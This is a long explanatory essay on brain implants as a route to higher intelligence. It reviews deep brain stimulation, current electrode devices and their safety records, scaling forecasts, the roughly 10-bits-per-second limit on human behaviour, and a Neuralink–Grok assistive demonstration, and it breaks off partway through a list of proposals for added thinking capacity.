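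Deep brain stimulation began partly by accident. Surgeons used to treat tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, after first testing the spot with electric current. In 1987, a French team led by neurosurgeon Alim-Louis Benabid reported that rapid pulses could suppress tremor without destroying the tissue. Because the pulses had the same effect as a lesion, many researchers assumed that they silenced the neurons. Later recordings showed that the pulses also make axons leaving the area fire, and some researchers now think this regular firing overrides an abnormal rhythm. Researchers still disagree about how much each effect contributes.

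But animal research led surgeons to the subthalamic nucleus, now a standard target for stimulation in Parkinson's disease. Researchers had found that it was overactive in monkeys with a drug-induced form of the disease, and in 1990 they reported that destroying it relieved the animals' symptoms. This gave surgeons a good reason to stimulate it, although there was no agreed explanation of how the pulses helped.

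Engineers are now improving the treatment in the same way. Martinez-Nunez and colleagues describe a study of four patients in which a program searched for brain activity that tracked the effects of each patient's medication. The program selected a rhythm at half the frequency of the stimulation. When a device used this rhythm to adjust the current, patients spent about half as much time with their most troublesome symptom. The program needed only a reliable input-output relationship, which could be tested against the patients' symptoms.

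### Why the same search has not raised general ability

Clinicians often find the right settings for a Parkinson's implant by trial and error. Suppose a device has four contacts, five strengths of current and three pulse rates, or 60 combinations. If a tremor responds within a minute, a clinician can try them all in an hour. Testing the same combinations for a one-point gain on a reasoning test would take about 4,000 hours, at the 67 hours per combination calculated earlier. Depression is an intermediate case. Its treatment has a clear medical goal, but according to Martinez-Nunez and colleagues, doctors have no simple clinical sign to guide them as they adjust the current.

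In patients, stimulation also has a fault to correct. It can stop a tremor or return an underactive thalamus to its former level of activity. Even so, *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports that only 58 of 145 patients improved after deep brain stimulation for conditions such as the minimally conscious state, which surgeons have been trying to treat this way since the 1960s. Nobody knows of a comparable fault that limits reasoning in a healthy brain. The participants who did worse with electrical noise also suggest that more activity is not necessarily better.

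A large effect would be much easier to find than a small one, because the number of tests needed falls with the square of the effect. A setting that added 10 points to the reasoning score would need only a hundredth of the testing, or about 40 minutes. If such a setting existed near the usual targets, doctors would probably have found it by now, since they often test patients' thinking before and after surgery. The most consistent change they have found is a loss of verbal fluency. We can infer little about the rest of the brain from these tests, because surgeons choose a few small targets to treat particular symptoms. They have no medical reason to try other places in healthy people, so a lucky observation like the one that led to the tremor treatment is much less likely for intelligence.

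## How many neurons implants can reach, and at what risk

An implant with more and smaller contacts than a deep brain stimulator could record and stimulate in finer patterns, and might produce effects that present devices don't. Several companies hope to build one, but the leading implants still have about a thousand channels or fewer.

### The leading devices

Neuralink's implant, the N1, is about the size of a US quarter. It has more than 1,000 electrodes on dozens of threads, each thinner than a human hair (Fortune, 2024). Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first one on 28 January 2024. According to Ashlee Vance in *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot then sewed the threads into his motor cortex.

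On 25 November 2026, Neuralink said it had worked with more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a trial called LINK, which may enroll people with ALS. Neuralink describes LINK as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence a company needs to sell a device. The FDA has approved the trial but not the implant, and Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Thirty people is a lot for this field, but in July 2024 Musk expected a thousand people to have implants by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

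Paradromics also puts electrodes inside the cortex, but uses fine wires. Paradromics (2026) reports that its first long-term participant received the Connexus implant in June 2026 and now uses it to speak through a synthetic voice, send texts and make phone calls. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that the device has 421 electrodes and repeats the company's claim that it can extract 200 bits per second. That figure comes from tests on sheep and does not show how fast a person could communicate.

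Other implants sit outside the brain tissue. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the cortex. PC Gamer reports that the company placed 4,096 electrodes on one person's brain, twice the previous record, though only for a short time. BISC, a chip that engineers at Columbia University and their partners described in 2025, also sits on the surface and has 65,536 electrodes, but it can record from only 1,024 at a time. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, describes Synchron's Stentrode as a self-expanding mesh tube with 16 electrodes, which doctors place in a large vein beside the motor cortex.

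Chinese teams have tried both approaches. NEO, from Tsinghua University, has eight electrodes that rest on the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. Beinao-1, from Beijing, has 128 channels and also does not pierce the cortex. A team in Shanghai has put flexible threads into brain tissue, as Neuralink does.

| Device | Placement | Electrodes | Use in people | Regulatory position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
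| NeuroPort, used in BrainGate | Rigid needles in the cortex | 96 per array | 14 BrainGate participants up to 2021 | Research trials |
| Neuralink N1 | Flexible threads in the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | FDA has approved a pivotal trial |
| Paradromics Connexus | Fine wires in the cortex | 421 | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Early feasibility trial |
| Precision Neuroscience | Film on the cortex | 1,024 per film | Short recordings, mostly during surgery | FDA clearance in 2025 for up to 30 days |
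| Synchron Stentrode | Mesh tube in a vein | 16 | Four in its first trial, six in a later US one | Research trials |
| BISC | Chip on the cortex | 65,536, with 1,024 in use at once | Main published results come from animals | Research device |
| NEO | On the dura | 8 | First person in 2023 | Chinese trials from 2023 |

The electrode counts do not measure what an implant can do, because a surface electrode and a needle tip pick up different signals. Demonstrations can also mislead. In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant steering an electric wheelchair with the implant. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) treats the video as a sign that the idea is feasible, but says the company still needs fuller evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness.

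### Threads that came out

In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads slipped out of his brain. Popular Science's *Neuralink seeks its next brain implant volunteer* quotes him as saying, "I started losing control of the cursor." Neuralink disclosed the problem on 8 May 2024 in a single paragraph of a blog post, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Later press reports put the loss at about 85 per cent of the threads. Reuters reported that the company had known of similar problems for years and had judged the risk too low to justify a redesign.

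The brain shifts slightly inside the skull, so a thread anchored to an implant in the bone can pull loose. Neuralink restored Arbaugh's control by changing the software to make better use of the combined activity of many neurons. This was possible because controlling a cursor takes little information. Losing most of its signals would do more harm to an implant that relied on thousands of separate ones.

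For the second participant, Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that the surgical team reduced the brain's movement during the operation and the gap between the implant and the brain. The company saw no thread retraction. Even so, Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were working. Other implants have similar losses. In the BrainGate trials, an average of 36 per cent of electrodes picked up spikes. An intact electrode can fail to pick up spikes because it is too far from any active cell.

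Neuralink says that after its changes the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious device-related adverse events. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays* (2026) collects these claims from the company's own announcements.

Signals can also fade after the electrodes have settled. Immune cells and support cells form a scar around the implant, and even a thin scar can matter because an electrode must be very close to a cell to detect its spikes. Electrodes also wear out. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a study of 980 electrodes removed from three people after 956 to 2,130 days. The study found damage to the coating, insulation, shafts and tips, though the link between damage and electrical performance varied with the electrode material.

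The long-term record is better than this might suggest. Over the BrainGate trials, the share of electrodes that picked up spikes fell by only about 7 per cent. A woman in the Netherlands used an implant on the surface of her brain independently at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. She used it less after the sixth year and stopped when control became unreliable, although engineers found no technical fault. The newest devices have been tested for much less time. Paradromics' *Preclinical Neural Signal Stability* reports 2.5 years of steady signals from a research version in sheep, but only 26 weeks of testing for the fully implanted device.

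### From a thousand channels to a million

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, who later co-wrote the microprocessor study, plotted how many neurons researchers had managed to record at once over about 60 years. The number had doubled roughly every 7.4 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks a large gain in problem-solving would probably need over a million connections, so it is worth working out when implants might reach that number:

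years needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present number)

Going from 1,000 neurons to 1,000,000 takes about ten doublings. That would take about 70 years at one doubling every seven years, or about 20 years at one every two years.

These forecasts are easy to get wrong. Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist who later co-founded Merge Labs, used the 7.4-year doubling time in an online discussion. Starting from an optimistic 10,000 neurons, he expected researchers to record every neuron in a mouse brain by 2030 and in a human brain by 2104. His own figures give much later dates. Reaching the roughly 10⁸ neurons in a mouse brain would take 13 doublings, or 98 years. Reaching all the neurons in a human brain, which he rounds to 10¹¹, would take 23 doublings, or 172 years.

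Implants for people have improved a little faster than the historical trend. BrainGate's first participant received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's received 1,024 in 2024, which is a doubling about every six years. In 2025 Neuralink set a goal of more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would require a doubling about every eight months.

Microscopes record far more neurons than electrodes do. In 2021 one laboratory recorded about a million at once in a mouse. But the neurons carried a fluorescent protein, and the researchers viewed them through a window in the skull, as in the MICrONS project. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so the method works only near the surface, and a microscope that scans a million cells may measure each one only about twice a second. These recordings therefore give little evidence of when a person could have a million-channel implant.

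Even with smaller electrodes, an implant would still have to handle large amounts of data. If it samples each channel 20,000 times a second and stores each sample in 10 bits, one channel produces 200,000 bits a second, and a million channels produce 200 gigabits a second. Sending only a four-bit spike count for each channel every 20 milliseconds would reduce the total to 200 megabits a second, but the implant would have to detect the spikes itself. This processing produces heat, and the surrounding tissue tolerates only slight warming.

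### Why stimulation is harder than recording

Software can separate a recorded signal into the activity of different cells, but it can't undo the spread of current from a stimulating electrode. The current needed to make a cell fire rises with roughly the square of its distance from the electrode:

I = k × r²

Here I is the current, r is the distance and k depends on the type of cell. With a typical k of about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre, a current of 20 microamps reaches cells up to 0.12 millimetres away. If a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains 30,000 neurons, about 240 lie within that distance. Raising the current to 80 microamps doubles the distance and reaches about 1,900 neurons. Not all of these cells fire, but a million electrodes would still not control a million neurons separately.

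A weaker current affects fewer cells, but the person may not notice any effect. A pulse of 20 microamps lasting 0.2 milliseconds delivers 4 nanocoulombs of charge. Halving the width of the electrode tip concentrates that charge on a quarter of the area, and if the charge is too concentrated, the metal corrodes or chemical reactions damage the tissue. The total charge also matters. In one animal experiment, 140 hours of 2-nanocoulomb pulses caused minimal loss of neurons, but that does not establish a safe limit for a device that runs all day for decades.

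Stimulation also interferes with recording. A spike may measure 100 microvolts at the electrode, while a stimulating pulse can reach a volt, ten thousand times as much. Amplifiers take a moment to recover from the pulse, so a closed-loop device can miss the brain's immediate response.

The longest human record of stimulation inside the cortex is reassuring, but only within narrow limits. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received more than 170 million pulses in the touch cortex over two to ten years. On 53 occasions a painless sensation continued after the current stopped, usually for less than ten seconds and once for about nine and a half minutes. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year, although one participant could still feel the stimulation after ten years. The researchers monitored the sessions closely and had rules for stopping.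 The five people received 623 hours of stimulation in total, which a device running 12 hours a day would deliver in less than two months.

### Infection, bleeding and seizures

The best safety data on electrodes inside the cortex come from Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*. Fourteen people with severe paralysis had implants for an average of 872 days. They had 68 device-related adverse events, about half of them skin problems around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp. Six were serious, about one per five and a half years of implant use. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and no device-related event caused death or permanent disability.

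Some of the events were nevertheless alarming. Two participants had seizures four days after surgery. Both had earlier brain injuries, and one had received no preventive medicine and the other had missed two doses. A third had a blood clot in the lung while he was off the anticoagulant he normally took. A fourth developed prolonged seizures more than 18 months after surgery, and doctors never found the cause. When surgeons removed one woman's array at the end of the trial, a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres across, including some cortex, came away with it. She had no noticeable ill effects.

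Fourteen people are too few to show that serious infection is rare. If each person had a 19 per cent risk of infection, the chance that none of the 14 would have one is 0.81¹⁴, or about 5 per cent. The results are therefore compatible with a risk that high. The same calculation for Neuralink's first 21 participants, if none had a serious event, gives an upper limit of about 13 per cent.

Older types of implant have been studied in more people. Rubin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 1,714 people who received deep brain stimulators for tremor. It found infections in 3.4 per cent, bleeding in 2.4 per cent and seizures in 2.3 per cent. In a trial of a stimulator for epilepsy, 12.1 per cent of participants had an infection at the implant site. For electrodes on the brain's surface, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives infection rates of 1 to 3 per cent, symptomatic bleeding in up to 4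 per cent and permanent neurological damage in under 1 per cent. Many of these electrodes were implanted only for a short time to monitor epilepsy, so the figures may not apply to a permanent implant.

The main concern with electrodes in a vein is clots. In Synchron's first trial, scans of the four participants showed no blocked veins after a year. The participants took two anti-clotting drugs for three months, then aspirin for the rest of the year. The trial recorded eight mild side effects, including bruising and anaemia. Xing and colleagues note that the trial cannot show how the vein will respond later or whether doctors could safely remove the device.

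If the tremor patients' bleeding rate applied to healthy users, 24 in every 1,000 would have a bleed in the brain, and the benefit to them is uncertain. The existing trials could also miss harm that would matter to healthy users, such as a slight loss of movement that a pianist would notice. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were already so weak that such a loss might have gone unnoticed.

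### Do electrodes kill more neurons than they record?

The neuroscientist Markus Meister proposed a "butcher number" for recording methods, the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. Benson-Tilsen asserts, without citing a source, that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record and that this does not scale safely to millions of connections. Nobody can count the dead neurons around an implant in a living person, but the electrode's volume allows a rough check.

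| Illustrative electrode | Volume in the cortex | Neurons in that volume | Neurons recorded | Displaced per neuron recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid needle, 0.08 mm wide and 1 mm long, recording at the tip | 0.005 mm³ | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Flexible thread, 0.04 by 0.005 mm and 3 mm long, with 16 electrodes | 0.0006 mm³ | 18 | 6 to 16 | 1 to 3 |
| Dense probe, 0.07 by 0.1 mm and 3 mm long | 0.021 mm³ | 630 | 200 | 3 |

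These estimates again assume 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. The estimates for the needle and the thread also use Norman's assumption that a working electrode records one neuron on average. The figure of 200 for the dense probe comes from Massachusetts General Hospital, where researchers recorded more than 200 neurons for five to ten minutes in each of two surgical patients. They used a sturdier version of Neuropixels, a probe that other laboratories use in small animals.

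An electrode only pushes aside some of the cells that the table counts as killed. The table also leaves out some deaths, because the needle that inserts a flexible thread is thicker than the thread, and torn blood vessels and inflammation can kill nearby cells. Benson-Tilsen's claim is therefore very plausible for rigid needles but uncertain for the thinnest designs. It hardly applies to electrodes on the brain's surface or in a vein, which don't pierce the cortex.

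Whether the damage rules out a million channels depends on where it occurs. If implants kill ten neurons for each one they record, a million single-neuron channels would kill ten million. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex, but it is as many as a patch of about 1.3 square centimetres contains. Losing such a patch in the motor cortex could weaken a hand, while the same loss spread thinly over the whole cortex might be hard to detect. Bleeding may be the greater danger, because each added thread could hit a blood vessel.

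### Ultrasound, living neurons and molecules

Norman argues that penetrating electrodes can't scale to the whole brain, however much engineers improve them. One alternative is to let neurons make the connections. Science Corporation, which makes the PRIMA eye implant, is developing a sheet of laboratory-grown neurons that rests on the cortex. The grafted cells can grow into the brain and form synapses, while electronics communicate with them from outside. In 2024 the company reported that mice had learned to respond when light activated the grafted cells. The method would avoid piercing the brain with wires, but engineers don't control which brain cells the new neurons connect to.

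Ultrasound can reach deep tissue without wires. To read activity, a probe sends pulses of sound into the brain and measures the echoes from moving blood. Active neurons receive more blood, and researchers have used this to decode the movements that monkeys were planning. The method can't follow individual spikes because blood flow takes a second or more to respond. To stimulate neurons, a device focuses sound waves on one spot, where the pressure can change how they fire.

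The skull limits both uses. The finest detail that ultrasound can normally resolve, or the smallest spot it can affect, is about one wavelength:

wavelength = speed of sound ÷ frequency

Sound travels through the brain at about 1,540 metres a second. At 15 megahertz the wavelength is 0.1 millimetres, but bone blocks most sound at that frequency, so surgeons have to open a window in the skull. At 0.5 megahertz the sound passes through bone much better, but the wavelength is 3 millimetres. At the density used above, a cube 3 millimetres on each side contains about 800,000 neurons.

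Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to get more detail by changing the neurons. It plans to connect with them through molecules instead of electrodes and to exchange signals by methods such as ultrasound. The company launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, including an investment from OpenAI. In its launch announcement, it described its aims but reported no working interface.

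Earlier laboratory work shows how ultrasound might be used to read and write neural activity. Some microbes make gas-filled protein shells that reflect sound strongly. A neuron's calcium level rises when it fires, so if the neuron made a version of these shells whose echo changed with calcium, an ultrasound probe could detect the activity. For writing, researchers have used a virus to give mouse neurons a gene for a sound-sensitive channel, then used ultrasound to make those neurons fire. Nobody has combined the two methods in a device that reads and writes large numbers of single neurons in a person.

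These methods would avoid some surgical risks but introduce other risks. The virus that delivers the gene may reach only some of the intended cells or provoke an immune reaction, and surgeons cannot remove the gene as they can an implant. Calcium also rises and falls more slowly than a neuron's voltage, so an interface that reads calcium would blur the timing of spikes even if it reached millions of cells.

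## Whether a faster link to a computer raises intelligence

A faster link to a computer would help only people whose thinking has to wait for the link. Elon Musk believes this is true of everyone. He has said the long-term purpose of Neuralink is a high-bandwidth interface that would let people live in symbiosis with AI, and that a "bandwidth problem" stands in the way: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." His complaint is about output, since a person can take in a picture from a screen at a glance but replies one word or click at a time.

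In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that the eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, and that a large area of cortex specialises in interpreting them. An implant would have to improve on that rate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trace a figure of this size to recordings from guinea pigs. Researchers estimated that a guinea pig's retina sends about 875,000 bits a second, then scaled this up to the million or so fibres in the human optic nerve. Bostrom has a good argument against a faster link into the brain, but Musk's complaint about fingers is about output, and answering it requires knowing how much a person has to send.

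### How to count the bits in behaviour

Throughput depends on how many different things a person could do in the next second. The neuroscientist Markus Meister gave The Transmitter the example of a typist copying a manuscript. She could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, typing one of them conveys about 10 bits.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reach the same figure from the speed of an advanced typist, who manages 120 words a minute:

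2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English text carries one bit per character, rather than the 4.7 bits of a letter picked at random from 26, because English is predictable, and a letter that the reader could have guessed gives her very little information. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, since that doesn't change the text.

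Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it, to check whether the figure of 10 bits a second just reflects the speed of fingers, as Musk might argue. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied his for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. These competitors tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, but turning should take much longer if their hands were the main limit.

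Memory contests give similar results. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. A champion who memorised a deck in 12.74 seconds therefore took in nearly 18 bits a second. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister also list higher figures, of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, although their own calculation for spoken English gives 13. The 17-language figure is higher partly because that study used less context. It predicted each syllable from only the previous one, which makes speech look less predictable than it is to someone who has heard the whole sentence. "About 10" is therefore a rough figure for rates between about 5 and 50.

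Even 50 bits a second is far less than the senses collect. Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, more than a hundred million times the throughput of behaviour. The optic nerve is a fairer comparison for an implant, because the retina compresses the signal before it reaches the brain. They put the nerve's capacity at 100 million bits a second or less, which is still up to ten million times the throughput of behaviour.

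"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" calls it an illusion for Elon Musk to believe that a faster link would let his brain communicate more quickly with a computer. A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all, but could only do them one at a time. The paper predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he had, and suggests he could use a telephone instead.

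### Objections to the estimate

In a published reply, summarised by Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They say this control involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and most of a person's throughput. But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

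Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* tries to put a number on movement. If each of 14 major joint groups can be in any of ten positions, and a computer records the positions ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

The company makes high-data-rate implants, so it has an interest in the number being large. The calculation also assumes that every joint can jump to any position at any moment, but real joints move smoothly and together.

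The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests how a high rate for movement and a low rate for decisions can both be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may decide only a few times a second which face to turn. Practised movements, the spinal cord, the cerebellum, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details.

Sensory and motor detail still matters to people who have lost it. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robot with a few spoken words, and that a blind person could listen to a computer describing the scene. Paradromics replies that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it, and that telling a robot to throw a basketball is not much of a game. This is a good reason to build fast implants to restore lost abilities, but not to expect higher intelligence from them. Paradromics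 itself observes that if minds are so much slower than bodies, that undermines the idea that input and output hold people back.

The rate may not be constant, either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people processed more information per second when the task was harder. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated that cognitive control, which selects and prioritises what reaches the conscious mind, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second. Neither result suggests that a faster link would let people send thousands of bits a second.

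But nobody has ruled out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang points out that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies to do ordinary tasks, so they don't show how fast such a stream might be. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is more pessimistic. Scientific American quotes him as saying that neural engineering may be unable to get around the limit, though he admits that nobody knows why the limit exists.

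Even if the inner stream were faster, bits per second do not measure the quality of a thought. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so her choice conveys about 5 bits whether she is a beginner or a grandmaster. If she makes 40 moves in two hours, she produces about 200 bits, or 0.03 bits a second. Her hand could send moves hundreds of times faster than she can find good ones. According to Zheng and Meister, even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Examining a thousand lines of play at once would be a huge advantage, but a faster way to report her move would not let her do that.

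### Words, clicks and electrodes

At one bit per character and five characters per word, we can convert any speed in words to bits:

bits per second = words per minute × 5 ÷ 60

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell's speech implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's early speech result | 75 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13.3 |
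| Silent reading | 238 | 19.8 |

Counting the space after each word raises every figure by a fifth, so reasonable estimates are roughly 7 bits a second for Neuralink's participant and 15 for ordinary speech. These figures don't account for mistakes, which reduce the useful information.

Suppose an implant let a healthy person write as fast as she talks. If she writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day and types 40 words a minute, typing takes 25 minutes. At a talking speed of 160 words a minute, it would take about 6 minutes. She would save 19 minutes, or 4 per cent of her day, and could save about as much by dictating.

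The number of electrodes is a poor guide to any of these speeds. Harrell's decoder receives 25,600 numbers a second from his implant (512 every 20 milliseconds) and produces words at about 5 bits a second. Jiang separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much neural activity the device can record, how much a program can decode from it, and how much the person can confirm and express. Recording more activity can make a slow message much more reliable without making it faster.

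In the EEG experiment reported in *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, a program extracted an average of 701 bits a minute about the pattern a person was looking at, but people could use only 183 bits a minute to control the system. The system offered 32 targets and allowed 1.5 seconds for each choice, which limited control to 5 bits every 1.5 seconds, or 200 a minute. The program extracted 1,262 bits a minute from the person with the clearest signals, who reached that limit of 200 for control. A better-designed menu might raise the limit, but the user would still have to make each choice.

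Researchers often score cursor control with a grid of squares, one of which lights up as the target:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares on the grid. With 900 squares, each correct click counts for about 9.8 bits. In 2024, Neuralink reported that Noland Arbaugh had scored 4.6 bits a second in his first research session and later reached 8.0, and that its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. Scoring 8 bits a second on a 900-square grid would take about 49 correct clicks a minute.

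That is remarkable for a man who cannot move his hands, but it is only about four fifths of what the engineers managed with theirs. It also comes from the company's own test, and scores from different tests shouldn't be compared directly. People score lower even with a mouse in a different test, which measures how quickly they reach targets of various sizes and distances. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for the mouse in that test and 0.3 to 0.5 for the Brainfingers headband, which needs no surgery.

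Arbaugh's 8 bits a second also doesn't measure how fast he thinks, because the computer showed him which square to click and he didn't have to work it out.

### The Grok demonstration

In autumn 2026, Neuralink showed a way to do more with a slow link. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* describes a prototype used by a participant with ALS who can no longer move or speak. The participant silently says "Hey Neuralink" followed by a request, and Grok, an AI agent, controls the computer to carry it out. Engineers tested the system during a 72-hour session at the participant's home. The software detected when the participant was trying to speak, so nobody had to press a button to start or stop it. An app called Bloom also fed a synthetic voice into iPhone calls, which could open with a recorded explanation that the caller was using an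 assistive device.

The gain for this participant could be very large, because one sentence can replace hundreds of cursor movements, each of which takes effort and risks a mistake.

A person who can talk could give Grok the same instruction through a microphone. A 12-word request takes about 10 seconds through the implant at 75 words a minute, 4.5 seconds to say aloud, and 18 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. If the agent then works for ten minutes, the choice of method hardly affects when it finishes. The implant would let her give the instruction silently with her hands full, but it is hard to justify brain surgery for that convenience.

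The demonstration weakens Musk's argument about bandwidth. As agents become more capable, they need fewer instructions for the same work, so less has to pass through the link. In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader compared people using AI tools to soldiers on horseback, who had a great military advantage without any physical interface to the horse.

A researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania similarly calls it an "illusion" that lots of data go into and out of the brain, since people can read faster than they can understand and type faster than they can make meaningful decisions. He would rather explain to a computer what he wants and let it report back. A chess player can use a computer's suggestions without having the computer built into her head. A surgeon might do better by telling an intelligent machine to remove a tumour than by controlling every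 movement of the scalpel.

Someone who supervises many agents would have more instructions to give, and might spend much more of her day typing or talking. But she would also have to read their reports and decide what to do next. A faster output channel would help only until reading and deciding became the slowest steps.

### What a direct link could still add

Anders Sandberg, who studied human enhancement at Oxford and trained in computational neuroscience, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that for healthy users, an implant that only supplies information would have to be much better than phones, screens or virtual reality. He thought people might be more tempted by something they could not get any other way, such as an implant that let them set their own body weight. He expected most of the important uses to involve communication in both directions, and thought that reading brain signals well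 would be of limited use without also being able to write them well.

Reading brain signals could still make some tasks less tiring or reduce delays. *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?* gives the example of stopping a brain-controlled wheelchair in an emergency. The command to stop may be only one bit, but sending it takes two and a half seconds at 0.4 bits a second, compared with an eighth of a second at 8 bits a second. A healthy person's nerves and muscles are already fast, so reading a command directly from her motor cortex might save about a tenth of a second, provided decoding did not take just as long. This could matter in a video game or in remote surgery, but not when she is writing or solving a problem.

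Prediction could save more time. A computer might use brain activity to guess a whole sentence before the user has said it, so that she only has to approve it. Jiang accepts that this could produce real gains, but the user still has to check the guess. At the speeds in the table, she would need about 3 seconds to read a 12-word sentence and 4.5 to say it. If she has to say it herself whenever the guess is wrong, then on average each sentence takes:

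time = 3 + (1 − q) × 4.5 seconds

Guessing saves time only if q, the share of guesses that are right, is above about two thirds, and even perfect guesses would cut the time by only a third. Not checking the guesses would be faster but riskier. Jiang notes that a word active in the brain may be only one of several candidates, and that a person may prepare an action and then cancel it. Sandberg worried that an implant could send an insulting message that came from "just one part of my brain".

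The case for a direct link is better for thoughts that are hard to put into words. Describing something takes time and can also make people worse at recognizing it. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which people watched a video and later tried to identify a face from it. In 31 laboratories, people who described the face straight after the video identified it correctly 4 percentage points less often than people who did not describe it. In 22 laboratories that waited 20 minutes before asking for the description, the difference was 16 points. An architect may similarly lose some of the detail of a shape she imagines when she has to explain it.

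If a decoder could turn her idea into a picture, she could see at a glance whether it was right, using the fast input channel that Bostrom describes. She might then try out more designs in an afternoon. But the decoder would have to read an image she had invented, and the speech decoders produced mostly gibberish from open-ended thought. Software could not use spelling and grammar to correct the picture, and an image generator might fill the gaps with plausible details that she never imagined. She could also sketch the shape, which needs no decoder and may help her work out what she wants.

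The last possible advantage is access to data that don't suit any sense organ, such as the infrared signals in the rat experiments. As Bostrom argues, a screen can usually make such data visible. The University of Pennsylvania interviewee is more interested in the equivalent for output, and thinks brain interfaces would suit machines that do things a human body can't, such as a very strong robot. Using such a machine would extend what a person can do physically, but wouldn't necessarily improve their reasoning.

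A computer might help more with thinking if it could read brain states that people do not notice or cannot report accurately. Jiang lists fatigue, biases in attention and error signals among what a high-bandwidth implant might detect. If software detected that a student's attention had lapsed, it could show her the last paragraph again. The implant would need to send perhaps one bit every few seconds, so the benefit would depend on how accurately it read her attention and hardly at all on the speed of the link.

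## Proposals to add thinking capacity

A faster link between a brain and a computer adds no thinking capacity to either. Some writers propose adding capacity with an artificial network that works alongside the brain, extra wiring between the brain's own parts, a connection to another person's brain, or lab-grown nerve tissue. Nobody has tested any of these as a way to improve thinking, so the case for each depends on argument and on experiments that scientists did for other reasons. *Simulating neural integration*, from the MIT Media Lab, describes experiments on merging people with AI as infeasible for now, because implants are at an early stage and there are significant ethical constraints. It uses language models to simulate the combination instead.

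### A network that predicts the brain

One proposal comes from writers who call it highly speculative and say they are not neuroscientists. Human babies already have unusually large heads, which makes birth difficult, so brains may have stopped growing for lack of room rather than because a larger brain would have been useless. The writers would add the extra capacity outside the skull:

1. Electrodes record from some of the neurons in the cortex.
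2. An artificial "helper" network learns to predict what those neurons will do a moment later.
3. Electrodes stimulate the neurons according to the prediction, before the brain would have produced that activity itself.
4. The brain's plasticity strengthens connections that make use of the early signals. The brain may also learn to send the network inputs that make its output more useful.

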